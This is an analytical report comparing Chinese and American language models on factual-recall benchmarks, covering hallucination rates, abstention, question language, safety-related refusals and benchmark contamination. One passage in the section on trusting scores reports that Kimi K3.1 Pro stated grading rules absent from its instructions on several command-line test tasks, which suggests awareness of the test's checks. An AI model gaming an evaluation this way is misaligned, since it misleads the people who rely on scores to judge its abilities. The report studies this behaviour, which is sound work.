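| **United States** | | | | |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 (0309 v2) | Reasoning, April | Closed | 17% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | –, April | Closed | 36% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | –, March | Closed | 50% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | xhigh, April | Closed | 86% (calculated) |

The rates span 69 points within each country. If GLM-5's rate is set at its upper limit, the Chinese average is 54% and the American average is 47%. Country of origin accounts for only about 2% of the variance among the ten rates (all calculated). MiniMax changed its rate in one month by about eight times the gap between the two averages.

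American open-weight models vary too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51% at the benchmark's launch, one of the lowest then, and Jackson and colleagues found that this put its net score above those of the larger Kimi K2 models. They named OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, alongside MiniMax M2, as a model with strong general abilities but a hallucination rate too high for work that depends on facts.

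### Size doesn't predict how often a model guesses

Larger models tend to be more accurate, but they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates when Jackson and colleagues compared open-weight models by total number of parameters. Two fairly small models from the American chip company NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, had better net scores than other models of the same size or larger.

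The most extreme case came later, on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard of September 2026. MiniCPM5-1B, a Chinese model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, when tested without reasoning. It gave at most one wrong answer per 100 questions (calculated), so it must have declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. V4-Pro, which is about 1,600 times as large, had a rate of 94%.

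Rates also change between versions of the same size. MiniMax's rate rose by 21 points between M2.1 and M2.5. Moonshot's fell from 65% to 39% between K2.5 and K2.6, which both have 1 trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis found that V4-Flash's rate also fell with DeepSeek's July update.

Size could still have a modest effect that the large differences between developers hide. But it is a poor explanation for the gap between V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and a rate of 94%, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters and a rate of 25%.

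Closely matching models by size therefore matters less when comparing hallucination rates between countries than when comparing net scores. When each developer released its model and what it was trying to improve matter more.

### Chinese and American models of similar size

Only one pair matches well in both size and date. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with Google's Gemma 4 31B, both open-weight. Their net scores were −42 and −45, so the Chinese model was slightly ahead. The comparison does not include hallucination rates, but if both models had answered 20% of the questions correctly, the rates would have been about 78% for Qwen and 81% for Gemma.

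Google makes both Gemma and the Gemini models, and Gemini's net scores are among the highest. Gemma's low score therefore can't be due to its developer's country, and Qwen's similar score doesn't need that explanation either.

Two other pairs match in size but not in date.

| Chinese model | American model | Total parameters | Hallucination rates | Time between releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, reasoning | Llama 3.1 405B | 397 billion and 405 billion | 88% and 51% | 19 months |
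| Kimi K3, Max | Grok 4 | 2.8 trillion and 3 trillion | 51% and 64% | 12 months |

Llama 3.1 405B, an American model, guesses less than the Chinese Qwen3.5-397B, but the Chinese Kimi K3 guesses less than the American Grok 4. Neither comparison is fair. Llama dates from July 2024, doesn't reason before it answers, and uses all of its parameters for every token, while Qwen uses 17 billion. Kimi K3 benefited from an extra year of progress, and Grok 4's size is known only from Elon Musk's remark.

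V4-Pro, K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have no fair American match for size, because their main American rivals in April were closed models whose developers don't publish parameter counts. The Chinese models closest to gpt-oss-120b in Artificial Analysis' launch reports are about twice as large.

### The case for an origin effect

The best evidence that origin matters is at the top of the rankings. On 1 November 2026, closed American models had the three highest net scores on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 4 Carbon 54 at its High setting, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 48 and 46 at Max. On v1, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 at its high setting in September, 26 points more than Kimi K3 in July (calculated), so the new question set doesn't explain the lead.

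However, Fable 5.1's high net score comes from its broad knowledge, since its calculated hallucination rate is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon combines broad knowledge with frequent abstention, with a calculated accuracy of about 59% and a hallucination rate of 11%. No Chinese model with a confirmed score comes close to that combination.

The April results show a similar American advantage in accuracy. Claude Opus 4.7 and MiniMax-M2.7 had nearly the same hallucination rate, 36% and 34%, but Opus 4.7 answered about 46% of the questions correctly and M2.7 only 26%. MiMo-V2-Pro had a hallucination rate of 30% and answered 27% correctly (all three accuracies are calculated). Chinese developers have shown that they can make models that often decline to answer, but not yet that such a model can match the best closed models' accuracy. The American models could be ahead because they are larger, though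 their sizes are undisclosed.

The high rates at launch are also a real pattern. V4-Pro, V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-397B, its predecessor Qwen3-235B, and MiniMax's M2 and M2.5 all had rates between 88% and 96%. These models come from three of the six Chinese developers in the table. The three companies hire from the same universities and can read each other's technical reports, so they could well have picked up the same post-training habits. MiniMax's quick reversal doesn't rule out a national cause, because a shared habit can be easy to change.

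But two American developers, Google and OpenAI, released models with rates of 86% to 88%. If half the developers in each country have recently released models that guess at nearly every opportunity, the guessing doesn't need an explanation specific to China. Rewarding accuracy without penalizing wrong answers, for example, would encourage guessing in either country.

### What a proper test would need

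A proper test would compare Chinese and American models with the same total and active parameter counts, the same amount and mix of training text, the same reasoning setting and similar release dates. Artificial Analysis already uses the same prompt and grader for every model, but it can only test the models that developers release.

All six Chinese models in the table of ten developers are open-weight and all four American ones are closed, so any average difference between the countries could just as well be a difference between open and closed models. Adding American open-weight models such as Llama, gpt-oss and Gemma, or closed Chinese models, would help separate the two. MiMo-V2-Pro, a Chinese model that was closed in March, had a rate of 30%, close to that of its open-weight successor.

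The conclusion also depends on what counts as an effect of origin. American export controls limit which chips Chinese developers can buy. If that leads them to train smaller models, then origin reduces accuracy through model size, and a comparison of equally large models would miss this effect because it holds size fixed. It would show only whether a Chinese developer would produce a different model with the same resources.

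To get closer to an answer, several Chinese and American teams could each post-train the same open-weight base model with the same budget, without being told that abstention would be measured. Differences in how often the finished models declined to answer would then come from the teams' methods. This would test for national habits in post-training, but not for differences in the pretraining text.

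Even then, there would have to be many developers, because models from one developer share data, staff and methods. Ten Qwen models are therefore not ten independent pieces of evidence about China. If each developer counts once, the table has six Chinese observations and four American ones, with a standard deviation of about 29 points in each group. The 95% confidence interval from a standard t-test runs from the Chinese average being 37 points below the American one to 50 points above it (calculated). These results are compatible with no origin effect, but also with a large one in either direction.

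With that much variation, a study would need about 34 developers from each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference (calculated). The April leaderboard's charts covered 17 developers worldwide, six of them Chinese and seven American. The result would also depend heavily on which month's data the study used. Replacing M2.7 with M2.5 in the table would raise the Chinese average by nine points (calculated), which is more than the gap between the two countries.

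## Whether the language of the question changes the answer

If DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models do well in Chinese but badly in English, their English mistakes aren't evidence that they recall facts poorly in general. They may have learned many facts from Chinese text that English tests don't cover. DeepSeek gave this explanation for V3's English score in 2024, citing the extra Chinese text in the model's training data. If the explanation is right, these models should rank higher against American models in Chinese than in English, whereas if they store fewer facts, they should trail in both languages.

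### The first Chinese scores

Chinese SimpleQA provides the earliest evidence. He and colleagues, who built the test at Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, published these results in November 2024:

| Model | Weights | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Closed | 63.8% | 12.2% | 24.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 59.3% | 1.4% | 39.3% | 60.1% |
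| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Closed | 54.4% | 8.0% | 37.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-Max | Closed | 54.1% | 11.3% | 34.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | Public | 54.1% | 5.9% | 40.0% | 57.5% |
| moonshot-v1-8k | Closed | 48.7% | 5.4% | 45.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Public | 48.4% | 7.1% | 44.5% | 52.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.2% | 27.4% | 26.4% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-67B | Public | 43.5% | 14.8% | 41.7% | 51.1% |

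None of the DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot models beat GPT-4o on the Chinese test, but they came much closer than in English. GPT-4o's lead over DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 28 points on the original SimpleQA to 5 in Chinese, and its lead over Qwen2.5-72B fell from 29 to 11 (all calculated). Its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, grew from about 10 points in English to 13 in Chinese.

DeepSeek-V3 trailed GPT-4o by 13 points in English but led it by 9 in Chinese (both calculated). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 answered 68.0% of Chinese SimpleQA correctly, compared with 58.7% for GPT-4o and 55.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An easier test can narrow a gap between two models, but it is unlikely to reverse one that large. V3's results are the best evidence for the view that a low English score can come from the choice of training text.

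GPT-4o declined only 1.4% of the questions, fewer than any DeepSeek, Qwen or Moonshot model in the table, while Claude declined 27.4%. These figures don't fit the idea that Chinese models guess more than American ones. Claude got fewer questions right than Qwen2.5-72B, but it was right far more often when it answered.

He and colleagues observe that smaller models usually abstain more. In the Qwen2.5 family, the share of declined questions rises from 7.1% for the 72-billion-parameter model to 14.6% for the 1.5-billion one, while accuracy drops from 48.4% to 11.1%. But as a share of the questions each model failed to answer correctly, abstentions stay between 13% and 18% at all six sizes (calculated). This suggests that the smaller Qwen models declined more questions because they knew less, not because they were noticeably more cautious.

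In He and colleagues' confidence test in Chinese, every model, including OpenAI's, was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%. Calibration improved with size across the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o was also better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

### Chinese subjects and the Chinese language

A model could do well on Chinese SimpleQA because it knows more about China, or because it recalls facts of every kind more easily in Chinese. The scores by subject help to distinguish these explanations. They are F-scores, which combine accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted.

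| Subject | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V2.5 | Qwen-Max | moonshot-v1-8k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese culture | 39.4 | 50.4 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Humanities | 64.0 | 57.6 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Engineering and technology | 65.1 | 58.8 | 63.5 | 56.8 |
| Life, art and culture | 53.3 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 41.4 |
| Society | 68.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Natural science | 62.0 | 56.9 | 59.3 | 46.6 |

All three Chinese models scored higher than GPT-4o on Chinese culture and lower on everything else. The open-weight Qwen2.5-72B was also trained in China, but it scored only 36.3 on Chinese culture, below GPT-4o.

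But Chinese culture makes up only about a tenth of the questions, so it can't account for most of the narrowing. On the other five subjects, V2.5 was only 3 to 9 points behind GPT-4o (calculated), compared with 28 points in English. Either V2.5 recalled general facts better in Chinese, or the Chinese questions were about better-known facts. The annotators checked answers against sources such as Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, so even the general questions may be skewed toward facts that Chinese websites cover well.

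Some models ranked very differently in the two languages. ByteDance's Doubao-pro-32k rose from 12th on SimpleQA to 2nd on Chinese SimpleQA, while GPT-4 dropped from 3rd to 9th. OpenAI's o1-preview came first on both.

### The 2026 scores

By April 2026 the top of the ranking was much the same in Chinese as in English. *DeepSeek-V4* reports these scores from DeepSeek's own tests. The last two columns show how far each model trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro, with SimpleQA Verified as the English test.

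| Model | Reasoning setting | Weights | Chinese SimpleQA | Behind Gemini in Chinese (calculated) | Behind Gemini in English (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | Closed | 85.9% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Max | Public | 84.4% | 1.5 points | 17.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Max | Public | 78.9% | 7.0 points | 41.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | xHigh | Closed | 76.8% | 9.1 points | 30.3 points |
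| Claude Opus 4.6 | Max | Closed | 76.4% | 9.5 points | 29.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | Thinking | Public | 75.9% | 10.0 points | 38.7 points |
| GLM-5.1 | Thinking | Public | 75.0% | 10.9 points | 37.5 points |

V4-Pro scored 84.4% in Chinese and 57.9% in English, but this gap doesn't show that it knows far more in Chinese. The two tests use different questions, and the Chinese ones are easier because they had to pass a looser difficulty filter. Every model in the table scores higher in Chinese, including the American ones.

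The gaps between models aren't directly comparable either, because scores are closer together on an easy test. DeepSeek probably trained V4-Flash and V4-Pro on a similar mix of languages, yet V4-Pro's lead over V4-Flash falls by 77%, from 23.8 points in English to 5.5 in Chinese. V4-Pro's deficit to Gemini shrinks by 92% (all figures calculated). The easier questions could therefore explain most of that 92% reduction, and language little of it.

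V4-Pro also gains little on Claude Opus 4.6 when the questions are in Chinese. In the Think High setting, the two models have the same score in English, and V4-Pro scores 77.7% in Chinese, about a point more than Claude. With 3,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points (calculated), so the difference could be chance. In Think Max, V4-Pro leads Claude by 8 points in Chinese, compared with nearly 12 in English.

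V4-Flash is the exception, because its position relative to the closed models reverses. In Think Max, it trails Claude by 12 points in English but leads by 2.5 in Chinese, where it also overtakes GPT-5.4 (all calculated). The Chinese test probably contains few of the obscure facts that a small model fails to store, and more facts that appeared less often in the training data of Claude and GPT-5.4. Alternatively, Claude may decline to answer more often in Chinese than in English, but DeepSeek's table gives no abstention figures to check this.

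Kimi K2.6 trails Claude by 9 points in English but by only half a point in Chinese (both gaps are calculated). This is only weak evidence that K2.6 is stronger in Chinese, because the Chinese test is easier, which narrows gaps anyway. K2.6 clearly trails V4-Pro in both languages.

More reasoning raises scores in Chinese too. V4-Pro scored 75.8% in Non-think mode and 84.4% in Think Max, while V4-Flash rose from 71.5% to 78.9%. These scores are for the April preview, not the August revision of V4-Pro.

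### DeepSeek-R1's lower score

DeepSeek-R1 came out a month after V3 and uses the same base model, so the two should have stored nearly the same facts. R1 scored five points higher than V3 on English SimpleQA, at 30.1%, but about four points lower on Chinese SimpleQA, at 63.7%.

DeepSeek attributed the Chinese result mainly to R1's tendency to refuse certain questions after safety training, and claimed that R1 would have scored over 70% without that training. Scores from successive stages of R1's development offer a partial check on this claim. R1-Zero is a separate version that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning alone. Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3 are intermediate versions of R1.

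| Version | What DeepSeek had added | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning only | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| R1 Dev1 | A small set of conversational examples | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1 Dev3 | More examples, including general tasks | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 | Final reinforcement learning, including safety | 30.1% | 63.7% |

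In the final stage, the English score rose by 5.2 points while the Chinese score fell by 3.2 (both calculated). This is the stage in which DeepSeek rewarded safe replies, using a separate model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe. The timing fits DeepSeek's explanation, but DeepSeek also rewarded helpfulness and correct reasoning in this stage, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the safety reward.

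No version in the table reached 70%, so DeepSeek's claim refers to a model whose score it didn't publish. The claim is still plausible, because R1 would have reached about 72% (calculated) if the final stage, without its safety reward, had raised the Chinese score as much as it raised the English one.

Two other results support DeepSeek's explanation. On C-Eval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in Chinese, R1 scored 91.8% and V3 86.5%, so R1 had not become generally worse in Chinese. This is weak evidence about stored facts, though, because reasoning helps with exam questions. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) found that R1 refused 67.6% of risky Chinese questions and V3 59.8%. DeepSeek's explanation requires R1 to refuse more often, but these were questions that a model was supposed to refuse. The open-weight Qwen1.5-32B-Chat refused about 78% of them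 (calculated), so DeepSeek's models weren't unusually strict.

To lose at least 6.3 points through refusals, R1 must have refused at least 189 questions that it would have answered correctly. If it would have answered 70% of the refused questions correctly, it refused about 270, or 9% of the test. These figures are all calculated. DeepSeek did not publish R1's abstention rate or the questions it refused.

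### Ignorance and restricted topics

Chinese SimpleQA counts both "I don't know" and "I can't discuss this topic" as not attempted because neither reply contradicts the reference answer, even though models give them for different reasons.

A third kind of reply, the official statement, is harder to classify. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that R1-0528, the May 2025 revision, answered politically sensitive questions with ready-made official positions, such as that Tibet is an inalienable part of China. The original R1 had been subtler, for example leaving out certain facts or dismissing critical ones as "bias". Under the rules of He and colleagues, an official statement that avoids the question counts as not attempted, while one that contradicts the reference answer counts as wrong. A revision that only reworded a model's evasions could therefore change its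 abstention rate on these topics.

Refusals on restricted topics can distort scores in two directions. Suppose a model answers all 1,000 questions on a test and gets 600 right. Its developer then trains it to refuse 100 questions on restricted topics, including 70 it would have answered correctly.

| Version (invented) | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
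| Before | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| After | 530 | 370 | 100 | 53% | 79% |

The second version has the same knowledge as the first and still guesses at every question outside the restricted topics, even though it appears to have less knowledge and to detect more often that it lacks an answer.

Reporting abstentions by topic can help testers distinguish uncertainty from restriction. A model that declines obscure questions in chemistry, law and film is probably unsure of the answers, while one that declines only questions about Chinese politics, including easy ones, is probably following a restriction. Testers should also record whether they used downloaded weights or the developer's own service. DeepSeek's service passes R1's replies through an additional filter, whose instructions require compliance with local policies and laws. Running the downloaded weights avoids this filter but not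 the refusals that R1 learned in training.

### The same facts in different languages

Chinese SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified don't ask the same questions, so they can't show whether V4-Pro recalls a given fact in one language but not the other. If a model answers the same question correctly in Chinese but not in English, it has stored the fact and failed to retrieve it, unless the right answer was a lucky guess. If it fails in both languages, it probably never learned the fact. Translating questions can also cause problems, since a question about a Colombian municipality may use a Chinese form of the name that hardly appears anywhere.

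*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) explains that greater accuracy tends to raise agreement between the two answers, since a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent. Counting how often they agree is therefore not enough. The study sorts each pair by whether both answers are correct, one is or neither is, and takes this into account when comparing consistency. Pairs with two wrong answers are especially useful for telling guesses from false beliefs. A model that gives the same wrong date in both languages has probably stored it, while one that gives two different dates is more likely to be guessing.

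*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) asked four models for the same facts in several languages, including the open-weight Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each fact, the researchers collected ten answers at each of two levels of randomness, varied the wording of the prompt and converted all the answers into English. They then measured how much the answers differed between languages with the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two distributions of answers P and Q with average M, it is

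$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)},$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if a model gives the same mix of answers in both languages and 1 if the answers never overlap. If a model names one city 80% of the time in one language and a rival city 80% of the time in the other, with no third answer, the distance is about 0.53 (calculated).

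In a study of Qwen and three American models, Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4 Maverick, answers were systematically unstable across languages, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese developers. Because the study later concentrated on German, Spanish and Bulgarian, it is better evidence that language matters in general than that Qwen has an advantage in Chinese.

The ability to recognize a false statement seems to carry over between languages better than recall does. *SWORD* (2026) used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to distort 500 statements, and tested models on them in Western and East Asian languages. Qwen3 and Gemini remained accurate in all the languages. Llama and Mistral models did well in Western languages but made many mistakes in East Asian ones, especially on harder statements. Although Qwen3 showed no weakness in English on this task, it might still recall fewer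 facts in English, because judging a statement is easier than producing a name or date from memory.

*SWORD* also recorded how often each model replied that it was unsure. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B gave this reply for 6.8% of the statements, at similar rates across languages. The Llama and Mistral models averaged fewer than one such reply per 500 statements, so their extra mistakes in East Asian languages were wrong answers rather than unsure replies. Switching reasoning on made unsure replies less common for Qwen3-8B but more common for Qwen3-14B.

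Reasoning could also let a model recall a fact in one language and state it in another. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek discouraged this with a reward based on the share of words in the target language, because people find text in one language easier to read. When DeepSeek tested the reward on a 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores stayed about the same and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek did not report the effect on factual recall. If mixing languages helps a model recall facts it learned from English text, the reward could make it answer fewer factual questions correctly in Chinese.

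A model's internal signals of confidence may carry over between languages even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. *Shared Doubt* (2026) used French data to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict whether Qwen3-8B's answers were right. The probe was then tested on other data, including MKQA, a set of questions translated into many languages. In one set of MKQA results, the probe had an AUROC of 82% and a calibration error of 12%, compared with 71% and 70% for Qwen3-8B's stated confidence.

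These Qwen models have 8 to 30 billion parameters, and the effect of switching to Chinese can differ between two sizes of the same model, as it does between V4-Flash and V4-Pro. A direct test of V4-Pro or Kimi K2.6 would have to give the model translated versions of the same questions and record its wrong answers and abstentions separately for each language.

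## Whether the scores can be trusted

A score on a fact test can mislead if the model saw the questions in training, or if testers use different reasoning settings, instructions or graders, or leave a search tool on. These problems matter most when they affect one model more than the others. Only a large distortion would overturn the main results so far, such as V4-Pro scoring 17.7 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, or the 55-point gap between the hallucination rates of V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

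### The jump in Qwen3's SimpleQA score

In July 2025 Alibaba updated Qwen3-235B-A22B, the open-weight model it had released in April. The new version, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, also has public weights and is the same size. The April model could answer with or without reasoning first, whereas Instruct-2507 never reasons first, as Willison noted in *Qwen/Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507*. The model card by Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives these scores, all for models answering without reasoning:

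| Model | Weights | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Public | 54.3% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4o (0327) | Closed | 40.3% | 60.2% |
| Kimi K2 | Public | 31.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Public | 27.2% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 22.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (April) | Public | 12.2% | 60.8% |

The English score rose by 42 points, or about 1,820 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions (both calculated). That is hard to reconcile with the usual relation between model size and recall. Instruct-2507 beat Kimi K2 by 23 points with less than a quarter as many parameters. In Chinese it matched V4-Pro, a model almost seven times as large, which scored 84.4% nine months later in its highest reasoning setting.

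The model card lists "substantial gains in long-tail knowledge coverage across multiple languages" but doesn't explain how Alibaba achieved them. Long-tail knowledge means facts that few texts mention. According to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, Alibaba did not disclose the update's training data or methods. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosure of how it acquires training data.

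The most specific criticism came from phil111, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and concerned a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model from the same update. In *An Improvement, But Q3 30b Still Has Very Little General Knowledge*, phil111 gave the model 57.1 out of 100 on a personal test of popular knowledge, below the 62.1 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which is a tenth of its size. One of the model's answers had the wrong actor for a main character in the sitcom *Two and a Half Men*. phil111 estimated that the model's knowledge justified a SimpleQA score of about 3%, and argued that a notably higher score would have to come from contamination, meaning that test questions had entered the training data. In another discussion, *Test Scores Can Be Misleading*, phil111 accused Alibaba of optimizing its models for standardized tests, and another user called Qwen an "exam-taking machine".

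This is weak evidence about the 235-billion-parameter model, since phil111's test was informal and covered a different model. The previous 30-billion version also scored only 42.3 on that test, so the update seems to have added some real knowledge.

Alibaba could have raised the SimpleQA score by training on much more text about obscure facts of every kind. It could also have trained on questions that resemble SimpleQA's, perhaps generated from similar web pages. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the second approach "benchmaxxing", and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test's own examples enter the training data. A benchmaxxed model still learns real facts, but its score overstates how much it knows about anything else.

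### The 22% on Artificial Analysis' questions

Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 22% for Qwen3 235B on AA-Omniscience v1, far below the 54.3% on SimpleQA, but the two scores probably belong to different models. Three models share the name Qwen3 235B: the April model, Instruct-2507, and Thinking-2507, the reasoning version from the July update. The SimpleQA score is for Instruct-2507, which doesn't reason. Artificial Analysis used its result as a baseline for Qwen3.5-397B with reasoning on, so it probably tested one of the other two, which can both reason.

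If the 22% belongs to the April model, it is irrelevant to the July jump. If it belongs to Thinking-2507, it is more relevant, because any knowledge the update added to one July model should mostly be in the other too.

The two tests also differ in difficulty, but the April 2026 results give a rough idea of how their scores compare. V4-Flash scored 34% on SimpleQA Verified and 37% on AA-Omniscience v1, Kimi K2.6 scored 37% and 33%, and V4-Pro scored 58% and 43%. On that pattern, a model that scores 54% on SimpleQA should score about 40% on AA-Omniscience (calculated), although SimpleQA Verified is harder than the original test. Judging by its net score of −48 and hallucination rate of 90%, Qwen3 235B declined or partly answered only about 8% of the questions (calculated), so abstention can't explain much of the shortfall.

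The comparison therefore suggests that the SimpleQA gain didn't carry over to other facts. It can't prove contamination, even if Artificial Analysis tested a July model, because a model could genuinely improve at SimpleQA's trivia without improving at AA-Omniscience's professional subjects.

The errors in SimpleQA allow a better check. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, and Haas and colleagues later identified wrong reference answers. A model that learned the facts from ordinary text should usually not give those wrong answers. If Instruct-2507 gave them much more often than other models did, it was probably trained on the benchmark. Anyone can run this check, because the weights are public.

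### How much leaked questions can add

The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2.5 only excels at math thanks to memorized training data* describes research that attributes Qwen2.5's progress on math tests such as MATH-500 mainly to contamination. Training methods that seemed to work on those tests failed on newly written problems.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of contamination on the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers trained one copy on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete mathematics and science tests. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those tests, and the clean one averaged 42.5%. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the contaminated copy's score rose from 22% to 40%, but on another competition it didn't rise.

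The average gain of 10.8 points is only about a quarter of Instruct-2507's 42-point increase. But a short fact may be easier to memorize than a solution to a competition problem, so the same exposure could raise a SimpleQA score by more.

The effect of leaked test questions also depends on how often they appear in training and when. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted test questions with their answers into a model's pretraining text, repeating some four times and others up to 144 times. The effect grew with the number of repetitions but could fade as training continued. A few copies of SimpleQA on the web might therefore raise a model's score only slightly, while repeated exposure near the end of training could raise it much more.

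There is some direct evidence against heavy leakage for DeepSeek. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four open-weight base models several solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. If a model went on to write another question from the same test and its reference answer, that question counted as leaked. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 0.3% of TriviaQA this way, so these questions could have added at most 0.3 points to its score. Across 20 tests, giving no credit for leaked questions lowered its average from 78.0% to 76.5%. The average for Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from 85.2% to 68.6%.

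The method finds only questions that a model reproduces word for word, so it could miss answers that the model has learned. The researchers did not probe any Qwen model or include SimpleQA among their tests.

They found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated grading rules that appeared nowhere in its instructions on 9 of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on a computer's command line. K3 did so on 1 of 63. An automated judge made these counts, and the tasks don't test factual recall. Still, the results are a reason to wait for outside tests of K3.1 Pro before relying on Moonshot's own hallucination figures.

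### Public and private questions

Artificial Analysis keeps most of AA-Omniscience private. For v1, it published a tenth of the questions, which developers could have used in training, deliberately or by accident. A model trained on those questions should do better on them than on the private ones.

When Artificial Analysis launched v1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. On average, models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so there is no sign of widespread training on the public set.

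A single model that had memorized the public questions would also have stood out. If V4-Pro, which had a v1 net score of −10, had learned every public answer, its public score would be 110 points higher, at 100, and its private score would be unchanged. That alone would raise the average difference across 86 models by about 1.3 points and noticeably weaken the correlation. If the public questions still make up a tenth of the test, V4-Pro's overall net score would rise by 11 points. These figures are calculated.

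Smaller effects are much harder to rule out. A tenth of v1.1 would be only 300 questions, on which a model like V4-Pro would have a standard error of almost 6 points (calculated), so a model that had learned a few public answers could easily go undetected. Part of the agreement may also come from how the questions were selected, because Jackson and colleagues chose the public questions for v1 so that models' results on them would match those on the full set.

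The comparison also can't detect benchmaxxing, which should raise public and private scores alike. It applies only to AA-Omniscience, so it doesn't show whether we can trust Instruct-2507's score on SimpleQA, whose questions and answers are all public.

### What v1.1 changed

Most models score lower on v1.1 because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, not because the models got worse.

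In a hypothetical example, models P and Q take a 6,000-question test, and the tester then removes 1,000 questions that both answered correctly.

| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, before | 6,000 | 2,600 | 3,200 | 200 | 43% | 94% | −10 |
| P, after | 5,000 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 200 | 32% | 94% | −32 |
| Q, before | 6,000 | 3,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 57% | 54% | +33 |
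| Q, after | 5,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 48% | 54% | +20 |

P's net score falls by 22 points and Q's by 13, so the gap between them grows from 43 to 52. A wider gap between DeepSeek and Gemini on v1.1 than on v1 would therefore not necessarily mean that DeepSeek had fallen further behind.

Hallucination rates should change less between versions than accuracy or net score, because their denominator excludes correct answers. They could still move somewhat, since some models will have got the removed questions wrong.

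The smaller test is also less precise. For a model like V4-Pro, the standard error of the net score rises from about 1.3 points with 6,000 questions to 1.8 with 3,000 (calculated).

### Reasoning effort and instructions

Reasoning effort can change a model's score by more than most of the gaps between rival models. Moving from Non-think to Think Max raised V4-Pro's SimpleQA Verified score by 13 points. Without reasoning, it would have trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro's High setting by almost 31 points instead of 17.7 (calculated). But the difference between two high settings can be small. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at Max and 67% at Xhigh.

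Effort may also explain much of the difference between Kimi K3's two hallucination rates, which were 51% at Max effort on v1 and 77% at Low effort on v1.1. Removing easy questions shouldn't raise the rate that much, so the lower effort is a more likely cause. A change of grader between the two tests may also have contributed.

Instructions about declining to answer can have an even larger effect. In Zong and colleagues' tests of GPT-5 mini, one such instruction cut the attempt rate from 97% to 29%. A developer that tests its own model with one prompt and a rival's with another could therefore produce almost any ranking by attempt rate. Artificial Analysis avoids this by giving every model the same prompt.

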